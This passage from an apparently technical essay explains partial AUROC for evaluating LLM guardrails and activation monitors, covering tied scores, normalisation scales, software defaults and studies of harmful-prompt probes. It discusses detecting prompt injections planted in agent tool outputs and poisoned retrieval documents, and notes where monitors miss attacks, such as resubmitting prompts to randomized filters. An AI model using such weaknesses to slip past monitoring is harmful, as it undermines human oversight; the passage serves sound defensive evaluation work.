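where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the scores in both groups are normal, a is the difference between the two means divided by the standard deviation of the attack scores, and b is the benign standard deviation divided by the attack one. A computer then integrates the curve numerically from 0 to α.

Dodd and Pepe tested this approach on simulated data in which 30% of the positives scored far above the negatives, while the other 70% had the same distribution as the negatives. The fitted curves all had the wrong shape. One fitting method, even when restricted to the range of interest, underestimated the area up to a false positive rate of 0.05 by 18% and the area up to 0.20 by 40%. The counting method had very little bias. A guard that reliably recognises one family of jailbreaks but can't distinguish the rest from harmless prompts would produce similar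 scores, which is a good reason to count pairs rather than fit a curve.

### Tied scores

Flach (2007), in *UAI'07 tutorial on ROC analysis*, represents a tie between a positive and a negative as a diagonal step in the ROC curve, so a tie near the top of the ranking changes the partial area.

Suppose the attack at 0.80 scored 0.85 instead, tied with the top benign example. The curve would rise in a straight line from a TPR of 0.40 at an FPR of 0 to a TPR of 0.60 at an FPR of 0.05. The average height of that column is 0.50, so the raw area up to α = 0.10 becomes 0.05 · 0.50 + 0.05 · 0.60 = 0.055. Counting the tie as half a win gives the same result, 5.5 of 10 pairs.

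Code that sorts the examples and takes them one at a time will put one of the two tied examples first. The count is 6 of 10 if the attack comes first and 5 if the benign example does. A data file that lists all the attacks before the benign examples could therefore inflate the result. Scikit-learn avoids this by placing thresholds only where the score changes, so tied examples cross the threshold together.

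The half-win rule agrees with the area here because α = 0.10 doesn't fall inside a group of tied examples. When α does fall inside one, the two calculations give different answers, and the difference can be large for a guard with only a few possible scores.

### Guards that return only a verdict

A guard that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" has two possible scores, 0 and 1, so all the examples it flags are tied. If it flags 90% of attacks and 10% of benign examples, its ROC curve runs straight from (0, 0) to the operating point (0.10, 0.90), then straight to (1, 1).

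On the first line, TPR(u) = 9u. Up to α = 0.05, the line rises from 0 to 0.45, so the average TPR is 0.225 and the raw area is 0.01125. But the guard has no threshold with a false positive rate between 0 and 0.10. An operator with a 5% limit on the false positive rate can only turn the guard off, which catches no attacks.

To reach the line, the operator would have to make random decisions. Blocking a random half of everything the guard labels unsafe would halve both rates, to an FPR of 0.05 and a TPR of 0.45. This is a poor way to run a safety filter because, if each decision were independent, an attacker who sent the same flagged prompt three times would have an 87.5% chance of getting it through at least once.

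The result also depends on how the code handles ties. The trapezoidal rule gives 0.225. If the code counts pairs and requires the attack to score strictly higher, the result is 0, because the flagged attacks only tie with the flagged benign examples. If it counts each tie as half a win, the result is 0.45. That is twice the area under the line, because half a win is the average over the whole tied group, while α covers only the lower half of the slope. None of the three numbers measures how well the guard could rank examples if it returned a graded score.

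*TWGuard* compares guards on 133 unsafe and 532 safe prompts from a Taiwanese context. Llama Guard 3 8B wrongly flagged 14 of the safe prompts and missed 58 of the unsafe ones, for an FPR of 2.6% and a TPR of 56.4%. Interpolating along a straight line from the origin to this operating point gives an average TPR of 0.107 up to an FPR of 1%. The true average could be anywhere from 0 to 0.564, because the TPR can't rise when the threshold becomes stricter.

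Extra levels help only a little. Qwen3Guard, a guard from the same comparison, has three: safe, controversial and unsafe. Its FPR was 3.9% when "controversial" counted as a flag and about 1.3% when it didn't. This gives the curve two operating points, but below 1.3% it is still a straight line from zero.

When a guard's scores are unavailable, it makes more sense to compare other guards with it at its own operating point. Fomin (2026) did this for classifiers of malicious prompts in *When Benchmarks Lie*. At matched false positive rates on benign prompts, probes did better than Llama Guard and two other text-based baselines on indirect and agentic attacks. For the guard in the example above, we would check whether another guard catches more than 90% of attacks at an FPR of 10%. This comparison requires no interpolation for the verdict-only guard, but it doesn't measure performance at an FPR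 of 1%.

### Graded scores from token probabilities

For guards that are language models, the probability behind the first word can replace the bare verdict. *TWGuard* takes the logarithm of the first token's probability, which many systems can return with the text, and converts it back to a probability p. The score is then

- p, if the first token is "unsafe"
- 1 − p, if the first token is "safe"

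A log-probability of −0.02, for example, means p = 0.98. The prompt scores 0.98 if the word was "unsafe" and 0.02 if it was "safe". Most prompts now have distinct scores, so the ROC curve has many small steps instead of long straight lines. *TWGuard* used these scores to calculate AUPRC, but they can also be used to calculate partial AUROC, which depends only on how the prompts are ranked.

*TWGuard*'s method differs slightly from the formula in *OpenGuardrails*, which compares the logits of the two words directly. *TWGuard* uses only the probability of the word that the model wrote, so any probability on other tokens can distort the ranking. Suppose a model gives "unsafe" 0.45 and "safe" 0.44 for one prompt, and the reverse for another. If it writes the more likely word each time, the first prompt scores 0.45 and the second scores 1 − 0.45 = 0.55, although the first had the higher probability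 of "unsafe". This should be rare in a guard trained to begin with one of the two words, since they will normally share almost all of the probability.

Rounding is a bigger risk for partial AUROC. The measure depends on the order of the highest-scoring benign examples, and a confident guard gives many of these probabilities close to 1. Rounded to two decimals, 0.996 and 0.999 both become 1.00, which creates a tie where the order matters most. A coarse grid of thresholds has the same effect. Sorting by the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), keeps such scores apart, since 0.996 becomes 5.5 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. Sorting by the difference between the "unsafe" and "safe" logits also keeps them apart, and it is unaffected by the probability assigned to other tokens.

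Some guards, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, reason in writing before they give a verdict, so the first token doesn't contain the answer. The probability of the verdict word can still serve as a score, but it depends on the reasoning the model happened to write. That reasoning often already determines the verdict, so the probability is likely to be very close to 0 or 1. Averaging over several runs would give a more graded score but take several times as much compute.

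## Why the area is normalised, and how

The raw partial area is hard to interpret because its maximum is α, the width of the chosen range. A raw area of 0.05 is perfect when α = 0.05, but only half the maximum when α = 0.10. The documentation of MedCalc, a statistics program for medical research, warns against comparing raw areas across studies that used ranges of different widths.

Researchers usually normalise the area by dividing it by its maximum or by using a formula from McClish that also accounts for chance performance. For a given α, both methods only rescale or shift the raw area, so they can't change which of two guards scores higher on the same test set. But they produce very different numbers for the same guard.

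### Dividing by the maximum

Dividing by α gives the max-normalised partial AUROC, here called t:

t = A(α) / α

The normalised area runs from 0, for a guard that catches nothing in the range, to 1, for a perfect guard. It equals the average TPR over the range. For this reason, Carrington, Manuel and colleagues (2022), in *Deep ROC Analysis and AUC as Balanced Average Accuracy*, consider the name "partial AUC" misleading and prefer "average sensitivity" (sensitivity is the medical term for TPR).

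One of their examples is a model that predicts which intensive-care patients with sepsis will die within 96 hours. Its full AUROC is 0.82. Its average TPR is 0.67 over the lowest third of false positive rates, 0.84 over the middle third and 0.94 over the highest third. The mean of these three values is the full AUROC.

Random scores have a raw area of α²/2, so their average TPR is α/2, which is 0.025 at α = 0.05 and 0.005 at α = 0.01. Readers used to AUROC, where chance is 0.5, could easily mistake an average TPR of 0.40 for worse than guessing, although at α = 0.05 it is 16 times the chance value.

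### McClish's standardisation

McClish's formula keeps the two familiar reference points of AUROC, 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfection. The first step is to measure how far the guard has come from the chance area, α²/2, towards the perfect area, α:

(A − α²/2) / (α − α²/2)

This fraction is 0 for random scores and 1 for a perfect guard. Adding 1 and halving the result moves the chance value to 0.5 and leaves the perfect value at 1:

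s = ½ · [1 + (A − α²/2) / (α − α²/2)]

MedCalc's documentation credits this formula to McClish's 1989 paper, while *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* cites one from 2012.

Replacing A with α · t and simplifying gives a shorter version, which also makes it easy to convert in the other direction:

s = (1 − α + t) / (2 − α)

t = (2 − α) · s − (1 − α)

A guard that catches nothing in the range has t = 0 and gets the lowest possible score, (1 − α) / (2 − α). This is 0.474 at α = 0.10, 0.487 at α = 0.05 and 0.497 at α = 0.01, so nearly half of the scale from 0 to 1 is never used. The minimum is close to 0.5, the value for random scores, because random scores already catch almost nothing at low false positive rates.

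Carrington and colleagues object that the formula can give negative scores when part of the ROC curve lies below the diagonal. This can't happen when the range starts at a false positive rate of zero, because the lowest possible score, (1 − α) / (2 − α), is never negative, but it can happen when the range starts further to the right. *pROC* (Robin, Turck, Hainard and colleagues, 2011), which introduced a package for the statistics language R, applies the formula to any part of the curve, using the chance area and the perfect area for that part. Between false positive rates of 0.5 and 1, random scores have an average TPR of 0.75, and a classifier with an average of 0.40 would score −0.20. The objection rarely matters for guards, since the usual range starts at zero.

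### One result on three scales

Suppose a guard has a raw area of 0.020 at α = 0.05. Dividing by 0.05 gives an average TPR of 0.40. For the McClish score, the chance area is 0.05²/2 = 0.00125, so

(0.020 − 0.00125) / (0.05 − 0.00125) = 0.385

and the score is (1 + 0.385) / 2 = 0.69. The table compares this guard with several others at the same α.

| Guard | Raw area | Max-normalised | McClish-standardised |
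|---|---|---|---|
| Catches nothing in the range | 0 | 0 | 0.487 |
| Random scores | 0.00125 | 0.025 | 0.500 |
| Weaker guard | 0.010 | 0.20 | 0.590 |
| Guard in the example | 0.020 | 0.40 | 0.692 |
| Stronger guard | 0.035 | 0.70 | 0.846 |
| Perfect guard | 0.050 | 1 | 1 |

This guard catches 40% of attacks on average over the range, so its score of 0.69 is not a detection rate. When α is small, the McClish score is close to (1 + t)/2, halfway between the average TPR t and 1. The score therefore exceeds the average TPR by the most for weak guards. Differences between scores are also about half as large as the differences in average TPR. The guard in the example catches twice as many attacks on average as the weaker guard, but its McClish score is only 17% higher.

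The guard's score of 0.69 means that a random attack outscores, on average, 40% of the highest-scoring 5% of benign examples. An ordinary AUROC of 0.69 would mean that a random attack outscores a random benign example 69% of the time. The guard's full AUROC can't be worked out from its score, which doesn't cover the other 95% of benign examples. Its TPR is at least 0.40 at a false positive rate of 0.05 and can't fall after that, so the full AUROC could be anywhere from about 0.40, if the TPR stayed at 0.40 nearly all the way across, to 0.97, if it jumped to 1 just after 0.05.

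This mistake appears in published papers. *omicsNPC* (2016), which presents a method for combining different kinds of molecular data, uses the McClish formula with α = 0.10 and describes the result as lying between 0 and 1 and having the same interpretation as the full area. But the lowest possible score at that α is 0.474. The two measures also differ in the 25-score example, where the McClish score is 0.74 and the full AUROC is 0.93.

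For guards, the average TPR is usually the more useful of the two normalised scores because operators want to know what share of attacks a guard will catch. The main advantage of McClish's formula is its fixed chance value, which matters little when α is small. In the example, correcting for chance only lowers the score from 0.40 to 0.385, and the final step then raises it to 0.69.

### What common software returns

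scikit-learn's `roc_auc_score` returns the full AUROC unless the user sets `max_fpr`. With `max_fpr=0.05`, it returns the McClish-standardised partial AUROC for false positive rates from 0 to 0.05. The partial areas that Thorat and Caines calculated with scikit-learn are therefore on the McClish scale unless they converted them.

According to the R package pROC's *Compute the area under the ROC curve*, the function also returns the full area by default, but setting a range with partial.auc gives the raw area. The user has to turn on partial.auc.correct as well to get the McClish score.

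| Software and options | Result for the guard in the example |
|---|---|
| scikit-learn, default | Full AUROC |
| scikit-learn, max_fpr=0.05 | 0.69 |
| pROC, default | Full AUROC |
| pROC, partial.auc=c(1, 0.95) | 0.020 |
| pROC, partial.auc=c(1, 0.95), partial.auc.correct=TRUE | 0.69 |

So two researchers with the same data and α could report 0.69 and 0.020, and both would call the result a partial AUC. Neither function returns the average TPR of 0.40. An R user can get it by dividing the raw area by α, and a Python user can calculate 1.95 · s − 0.95 when α = 0.05.

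The range in pROC is also easy to get wrong. By default, the function treats the two limits as specificities, which equal 1 − FPR, so a range of 1 to 0.95 covers false positive rates from 0 to 0.05. Someone who enters 0 and 0.05 instead gets the area for false positive rates from 0.95 to 1. Even random scores have a raw area of 0.04875 there, and dividing it by 0.05 would give an apparent average TPR of 97.5%. The documentation recommends plotting the selected area to check it.

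When a classifier's partial area is below the chance value, pROC's correction returns a missing value and a warning. This can bias a bootstrap, which estimates the score's uncertainty by recalculating it on many random resamples of the test data. If the code drops the missing values, only the resamples with better results remain. pROC has an option that keeps the low scores so the bootstrap can include them.

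### Reporting the scale

Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) report their partial areas clearly in *Stemma*, although they don't study guards. They test whether one language model derives from another, for example through fine-tuning, merging or compression. A false accusation could have legal and reputational consequences, so they look closely at low false positive rates. They define the raw area, set α to 0.05, and print McClish's formula with its values for random and perfect rankings, so readers can convert every result.

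The main test covers 770 pairs of models, of which 98 are related. The last column of the table gives the published McClish scores converted to average TPRs.

| Method | Full AUROC | McClish-standardised | Average TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stemma | 0.967 | 0.944 | 0.89 |
| Model Provenance Testing | 0.556 | 0.613 | 0.25 |
| ZeroPrint | 0.617 | 0.610 | 0.24 |
| LLMmap | 0.665 | 0.568 | 0.16 |
| LLMPrint | 0.516 | 0.541 | 0.10 |

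ZeroPrint's full AUROC and McClish score are nearly the same, but they measure different things. The full AUROC means that the method ranks a related pair of models above an unrelated pair about 62% of the time. The McClish score corresponds to detecting only about 24% of related pairs on average at false positive rates up to 5%.

The conversion also makes improvements easier to judge. Stemma identifies related models by their answers to a set of multiple-choice questions. Adding a final step that ranks the questions that pass its filters, instead of choosing among them at random, raised the McClish score from 0.871 to 0.944, which corresponds to an increase in average TPR from 0.75 to 0.89.

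In the part of the test that uses pretrained source models, LLMmap has a McClish score of 0.487 and a TPR of 0 at a false positive rate of 1%. This is the lowest possible McClish score at α = 0.05, although it could be mistaken for almost half marks. LLMmap detected essentially none of the 49 related pairs at false positive rates up to 5%. Random scores would detect only about one on average over that range, so this result doesn't show that LLMmap is worse than chance.

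A paper that reports partial AUROC should state at least the FPR range and the scale, preferably with the formula. Naming the software helps only if the paper also lists the options used. "Partial AUC = 0.69 at 5% FPR" is ambiguous, because the average TPR could be 0.69 or 0.40, depending on the scale.

When a paper doesn't name its scale, readers can sometimes infer it from the reported values. A value above α can't be a raw area, and a value below (1 − α) / (2 − α) can't be a McClish score. The partial areas in *Granite Guardian* are too high to be raw areas. At a 1% limit, one of them is 0.170, which is also below the minimum McClish score of 0.497. If the paper uses one of these three scales throughout, that scale must be the average TPR.

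### Why scores at different limits are still not comparable

Normalisation gives every range the same maximum, but it doesn't make scores at α = 0.05 and α = 0.10 comparable. Widening the range can raise the max-normalised score but never lower it.

The proof needs only one fact about the ROC curve. Lowering the threshold adds flags and never removes any, so the TPR never falls as the false positive rate rises. Take two limits, α and a larger one, β. Let t(α) and t(β) be the average TPRs up to each limit, and let m be the average TPR between α and β. The average over the whole range is then a weighted average of its two parts:

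t(β) = (α/β) · t(α) + (1 − α/β) · m

To the left of α, the TPR is never higher than TPR(α), so t(α) ≤ TPR(α). Between α and β it is never lower than TPR(α), so m ≥ TPR(α). Together, these give m ≥ t(α). A weighted average of t(α) and something at least as large can't be smaller than t(α), so

t(β) ≥ t(α)

The two are equal only if the TPR is constant over the entire range up to β, apart from isolated points.

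A researcher could therefore raise a guard's score by choosing a wider range, without improving the guard. For *Granite Guardian*, raising the limit from 0.1% to 10% lifts the average TPR from 0.041 to 0.515.

At β = 1, the average TPR is the full AUROC, which is 0.871 for this guard. So the max-normalised partial AUROC of any guard is at most its full AUROC. A large gap between the two doesn't by itself show that a guard is unusually weak at low false positive rates, since even good guards have a gap. Comparing the guard with others at the same α is a better test.

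*A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* treats the normalised area's rise with α as a flaw, because a higher number for one part of the curve doesn't mean the classifier performs better there. McClish's formula subtracts the chance area, so its score can rise or fall as α increases, but it isn't comparable across ranges either.

For *Granite Guardian*, converting the average TPRs gives McClish scores of 0.520, 0.583 and 0.745 as the limit α rises from 0.1% to 10%. A guard that catches 60% of attacks with no false positives, and no more until its false positive rate exceeds 10%, has an average TPR of 0.60 at both α = 0.05 and α = 0.10, but its McClish score falls from 0.795 to 0.789. Random scores have a higher average TPR over the wider range, so 0.60 is a smaller improvement over chance.

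### Other ways to rescale the area

*A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* defines the concordant partial AUC as half the sum of the usual area below a section of the ROC curve and a second area to the right of that section. The second area measures the true negative rate (TNR), the share of benign examples that the guard lets through.

Carrington and colleagues argue that a measure of only part of the curve should reflect both rates, as the full AUROC does. They criticise an earlier paper for calling two medical tests equally effective based on partial areas. Over the same range of TPRs, one test had a TNR of 78% to 95% and the other 50% to 60%.

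To bring the concordant area onto a scale from 0 to 1, they divide it by its maximum. For a range from 0 to α in which the TPR rises from 0 to T, the result is

(α · average TPR + T · average TNR) / (α + T)

For the sepsis model, this gives 0.85 over the lowest third of false positive rates, where the average TPR is 0.67. The two measures can also rank classifiers differently. In one comparison from the earlier paper, a neural network had the larger ordinary partial area at the left of the curve, but a support vector machine had the larger concordant area.

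The concordant area is poorly suited to evaluating guards at very low false positive rates. When α = 0.05, every guard has a TNR of at least 0.95 throughout the range, and the TNR usually gets most of the weight in the normalised score. Suppose a guard's TPR rises steadily from 0 to 0.20 as the false positive rate goes from 0 to 0.05. Its average TPR is 0.10 and its average TNR is 0.975, so its normalised concordant score is 0.80, even though it catches at most one attack in five within the range.

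*Restricting datasets to classifiable samples augments discovery of immune disease biomarkers* (2024) rescales the rectangle between two points on the ROC curve to have an area of 1. This is the same as calculating an AUROC from only the examples scored between the thresholds at those points. If the rectangle starts at the bottom left corner of the plot, the result is A / (α · T). The guard in the last example would score 0.5, and so would a guard whose TPR rises steadily to 0.90 over the same range. The rescaling removes the difference in how many attacks the two guards catch, which is what an operator most needs to know.

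## When partial and full AUROC rank guardrails differently

The guard with the highest full AUROC may catch fewer attacks than its competitors at the false positive rates an operator can accept. This can happen because the area under the left edge of the ROC curve is only a small part of the total.

### How little the left edge counts

Split the area under the curve at a false positive rate of α. If t is the average TPR up to α and r is the average TPR over the rest of the range, then

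AUROC = α · t + (1 − α) · r

Neither average can exceed 1, so the range up to α contributes at most α to the full AUROC. A guard that catches nothing at false positive rates up to α and everything at higher rates has t = 0 and r = 1, which gives an AUROC of 1 − α. With α = 0.05, this guard has an AUROC of 0.95 but is useless to anyone who needs a false positive rate below 5%. Similarly, a guard with an AUROC of 0.99 may catch nothing at false positive rates below 1%.

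Setting r to 1 also gives the lowest average TPR that is possible for a given AUROC:

t ≥ (AUROC − (1 − α)) / α

An AUROC of 0.98 therefore guarantees an average TPR of at least 0.60 at false positive rates up to 5%, but the average TPR at false positive rates up to 1% could still be zero.

Differences between guards at low false positive rates shrink in the same proportion in full AUROC. If one guard's average TPR is 0.20 higher than another's at false positive rates up to 5%, this adds only 0.01 to its AUROC. The other guard can cancel this with an average TPR just over 0.01 higher across the remaining 95% of the range.

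### Two guards whose curves cross

If one guard's ROC curve is never below another's, the area under it is at least as large over every range of false positive rates, so full and partial AUROC can't rank the two guards in opposite orders. *The Dinegentropy of Diagnostic Tests* (2020) therefore applies the rule that a larger area means a better test only to curves that do not cross.

Guard A's curve runs straight from (0, 0.6) to (1, 1). It would have this curve if it scored 60% of attacks above every benign example and couldn't distinguish the other 40% from benign examples. Guard B's curve runs from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0.9) and then to (1, 1). Guard B places 90% of attacks in its top group, mixed evenly with the 10% of benign examples it scores highest. The verdict-only guard's curve earlier had the same shape, but guard B returns graded scores, so an operator can choose any point on its curve.

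| | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---|---|
| TPR at 1% FPR | 0.604 | 0.09 |
| TPR at 5% FPR | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| TPR at 10% FPR | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Full AUROC | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Max-normalised partial AUROC, α = 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.225 |

Guard A's full area is the average height of a line from 0.6 to 1, which is 0.80. Guard B's is 0.1 · 0.45 + 0.9 · 0.95 = 0.90. Over the first 5% of the FPR range, guard A's TPR rises from 0.60 to 0.62 and averages 0.61, while guard B's rises from 0 to 0.45 and averages 0.225.

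In the earlier example of a million requests with 1,000 attacks, both guards would raise 9,990 false alarms at an FPR of 1%. Guard A would catch 604 attacks and guard B only 90. But the curves cross at an FPR of about 7%, and beyond that guard B is better. It would make a good first stage in a system like Anthropic's, where a cheap guard can pass a tenth of all traffic to a stronger one. (F1 can favour either guard, depending on the base rate.)

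### What a given AUROC usually implies

Guards A and B are extreme cases. A simple model gives a better idea of the TPR to expect from a given AUROC. It is the binormal curve with equal spreads: both groups of scores are normal (Gaussian) with standard deviation 1, benign scores have mean 0 and attack scores have mean d. The difference between a random attack's score and a random benign example's score then has mean d and standard deviation √2, so

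AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

TPR(u) = Φ(d + Φ⁻¹(u))

An AUROC of 0.95 requires d = 2.33. The threshold that 1% of benign scores exceed is also 2.33, which is the median attack score, so the guard catches half of the attacks.

| AUROC | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

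ROC curves for different values of d never cross in this model, so full and partial AUROC always produce the same ranking. Small differences in AUROC matter near the top of the scale. In the table, an increase from 0.95 to 0.98 raises the TPR at a 1% FPR from 0.50 to 0.72.

Real scores depart from the model partly because benign and attack scores rarely have the same spread. If benign scores are spread twice as widely as attack scores, an AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a TPR of only 0.17 at a 1% FPR. At the same AUROC and FPR, the TPR is 0.75 if attack scores are spread twice as widely as benign ones.

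A few benign examples may also score far higher than the rest. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026), a study of attacks on a surgical robot, warns that AUROC can then remain high even though those examples determine the threshold. The robot's monitor makes 15,850 decisions per hour, so an FPR of 1% would mean about 160 false alarms per attack-free hour.

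Ties at the highest score can make low false positive rates (FPRs) unreachable, as they do for verdict-only guards. According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), if a share φ of benign examples gets the highest possible score, any threshold that flags anything has an FPR of at least φ.

Attacks are a mixture too, and Tehabsim and colleagues found detectors with a high AUROC but a low TPR on particular attack families.

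### Activation monitors under a false-alarm budget

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested whether monitors that rank examples well also work as alarms. The study compared monitors that read a language model's activations with monitors that use only visible information, mainly text, and with joint monitors that combine the two. It covered four prediction tasks:

- Models Under Pressure: whether an input describes a high-stakes situation
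- LASR: whether a small Llama model will refuse a request, judged before it writes anything
- AgentDojo: whether an agent will carry out an instruction that an attacker planted in a tool's output
- ST-WebAgentBench: whether an agent will fail at a task in a customer-management program

Only AgentDojo involves attacks in the usual sense, but the statistical problem is the same in all four.

For each task, Gao set thresholds on separate calibration data for false positive rate limits of 5% and 10%, then applied them unchanged to the test data. The thresholds had to keep the false positive rate within the limit with 95% confidence, assuming the calibration and test examples came from the same distribution. Gao also required a TPR of at least 0.80 at both limits. The results for the joint monitors were as follows.

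| Task | AUROC | TPR (actual FPR), 5% budget | TPR (actual FPR), 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 0.957 | 0.642 (0.7%) | 0.742 (2.3%) |
| LASR | 0.935 | 0.719 (2.4%) | 0.782 (9.1%) |
| AgentDojo | 0.799 | 0.026 (0%) | 0.579 (20.0%) |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

None of the monitors met the requirement. In the first row, much of the shortfall probably comes from a cautious threshold rather than from poor ranking at low false positive rates masked by a high AUROC. The calibration set had only 69 negative examples, so the only threshold that satisfied the 5% budget with enough confidence was the highest negative score. At that threshold, the monitor's FPR on the test data was 0.7%. The Gaussian model with the same AUROC predicts a TPR of about 0.48 at that FPR, so the monitor's TPR of 0.642 is better than expected.

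Comparing monitors on the same task gives stronger evidence against relying on AUROC. On Models Under Pressure, the text-based monitor had an AUROC of 0.940, only 0.017 below the joint monitor's. At the 5% budget, it caught 38% of the positives, while the joint monitor caught 64%. Both had actual false positive rates below 1%. AUROC ranked the two monitors correctly but gave little indication of how many more positives the joint monitor caught.

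On ST-WebAgentBench, Gao had 23 independent negative examples for calibration. If 5% of negatives score above some threshold, there is a 31% chance that none of the 23 do (0.95²³), so Gao couldn't rule out an FPR above the budget. A 5% budget requires at least 59 examples, and a 10% budget requires at least 29. The monitors therefore raised no alarms, which Gao reports as an abstention rather than as an FPR of zero.

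The AgentDojo results need the most care to interpret. Gao ran the agent ten times on each case and scored each attempt separately. A case counted as a false alarm if any safe attempt exceeded the threshold, and as a detection if any unsafe attempt did. One secondary monitor, which averages activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922 for individual attempts, but at the 5% budget it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt.

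These two numbers measure different things, and Gao warns against pairing them. The AUROC compares individual attempts, while the detection rate uses the highest score in each case. A case with several safe attempts has several chances to produce a high score, which pushes the threshold up. The main monitors have AUROCs of only about 0.80 when scored by case. The sample is also small. It has 38 positive cases, below the minimum of 40 that Gao had set, and catching none of them is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%.

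Even so, detection at low false positive rates was poor on AgentDojo. The text-based monitor had a case-level AUROC of 0.786 but caught only 2 of the 38 cases at an actual FPR of 2.7%. The Gaussian model predicts about 8 at that AUROC and FPR.

At the 10% budget, the joint monitor's actual FPR was 20% because the test cases differed from the calibration cases. Partial AUROC wouldn't reveal this problem. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) describes a larger failure in a defence against poisoned documents, which attackers plant for a model to retrieve. When the text contained shuffled filler, the defence had an AUROC of 0.953 and missed 32% of attacks at a 5% FPR, but at its deployed threshold it missed 98.6%. Resetting the threshold would fix most of this, with a known increase in false alarms, but it couldn't fix a guard that ranks attacks below benign examples.

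### Detectors with AUROC above 0.96

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, studied probes for harmful requests in 12 small language models. The models came from four families, each in a base version, an instruction-tuned version and a version with its refusal mechanism removed. Each probe used one direction in the model's activations, fitted to 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts. The test set had 670 harmful prompts and 750 benign ones, including 250 from XSTest that resemble harmful prompts.

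The simplest probe used the difference between the average harmful and average benign activations as its direction. Another adjusted that direction to maximise a smooth approximation of AUROC, and a third scored prompts by their angle to a learned direction. Llorente-Saguer also ran four existing guards on the same test set. The last column of the table below gives the TPR that the Gaussian model predicts from each AUROC. The values for the first three probes are averages over the 12 models.

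| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | Gaussian prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC-trained probe | 0.982 | 0.797 | 0.74 |
| Mean-difference probe | 0.975 | 0.706 | 0.67 |
| Angle probe | 0.962 | 0.607 | 0.57 |
| WildGuard | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.96 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.994 | 0.932 | 0.89 |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 0.576 | 0.55 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.939 | 0.304 | 0.44 |

Llorente-Saguer argues that AUROC alone makes the three probes look interchangeable, although their TPRs range from 0.607 to 0.797. This is a fair warning to readers who treat AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.98 as nearly the same. But AUROC and TPR rank all seven detectors in the same order, and the Gaussian model predicts most of the differences between the probes. For these detectors, AUROC's main problem is that it compresses large differences in TPR into a narrow range near 1.

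ShieldGemma is the clearest exception to the Gaussian pattern. It caught 80% to 95% of harmful prompts at a 1% FPR when the benign prompts were ordinary instructions, but only 15% to 31% when they came from XSTest. The XSTest prompts form a group of high-scoring benign examples, which raises the threshold for the whole test set.

Moving a probe between models caused a much larger departure from the Gaussian prediction. The mean-difference direction from the base version of Gemma 3 had an AUROC of 0.922 on the instruction-tuned version, compared with 0.979 for that version's own direction. TPR at a 1% FPR fell from 0.751 to 0.175, less than half the 0.37 that the Gaussian model predicts for an AUROC of 0.922.

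Reversals were rare and small. In two of the 12 models, the angle probe had the highest AUROC but the AUROC-trained probe had the highest TPR at 1% FPR. On the instruction-tuned Llama model, for example, the angle probe had an AUROC of 0.989 and a TPR of 0.809, while the AUROC-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.988 and a TPR of 0.857. The confidence intervals overlap on both measures, so chance could explain these reversals.

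### Training on the partial area

Developers can also use the area as a training objective. Llorente-Saguer's AUROC-trained probe maximises

(1 / (m · n)) · Σ σ(w · (x_i − x_j)), over all m · n pairs

where x_i is the activation vector of harmful prompt i, x_j is that of benign prompt j, and w is the direction that the probe learns. The sigmoid σ replaces the yes-or-no question of which prompt scores higher with a smooth function that a computer can improve in small steps. One way to train on partial AUROC is to include only the highest-scoring share α of benign prompts in the sum.

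A perfect score on either measure requires every attack to outscore every benign example, because an attack that outscores the highest benign example outscores all of them. The two objectives differ only in how heavily they penalize different ranking mistakes. Training on partial AUROC can lower the ranking of attacks that already score below many benign examples in order to raise other attacks above the highest-scoring benign ones.

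Gao trained the activation monitor on the LASR task using the partial area up to an FPR of 10%. Full AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% FPR budget the TPR rose from 0.778 to 0.811 and the actual FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Someone choosing by full AUROC would have picked the monitor that caught less and raised more false alarms at that budget.

This result was exploratory because Gao had seen the test results before trying the new objective. A separate version trained for the 5% budget failed, with the TPR falling from 0.719 to 0.574. One possible reason is that a narrower range leaves fewer benign examples to learn from, so the monitor may overfit to a handful of prompts.

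Training on full AUROC doesn't necessarily reduce performance at low FPRs either. At 1% FPR, the average TPR of Llorente-Saguer's AUROC-trained probe was 0.09 higher than that of the mean-difference probe. *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (2019), a medical statistics paper, instead maximises the TPR at one fixed FPR. Its method produces a decision rule that includes the threshold, whereas training on full or partial AUROC produces only a ranking.

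### When full AUROC is the better choice

Full AUROC is much more stable than partial AUROC because it uses every benign example in the test set. In Llorente-Saguer's study, an FPR of 1% corresponds to only 7.5 of the 750 benign prompts. For the AUROC-trained probe on the Qwen2.5 model without refusals, the 95% confidence interval was 0.975 to 0.986 for AUROC and 0.455 to 0.840 for TPR at 1% FPR. Partial AUROC averages over a range of FPRs rather than using a single point, but at a small α it still depends on the same few prompts.

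When two curves don't cross, full AUROC identifies the better guard and usually needs less data. It also doesn't require researchers to choose a range of false positive rates, which they could pick to favour their own guard. RAVEN II used AUROC for a related reason. It found the weakest attack that each of several signals could reveal by locating the point where AUROC reached 0.9, because any comparison at a fixed threshold would also have depended on how the threshold was chosen.

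These advantages matter most early in a project, when researchers want to know whether a model's activations contain a useful signal. Llorente-Saguer used AUROC on 50 harmful and 50 benign prompts to choose which layer of each model to read. With only 50 benign prompts, a partial AUROC up to an FPR of 1% would have depended entirely on the highest-scoring benign prompt.

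## How partial AUROC compares with F1 and precision-recall measures

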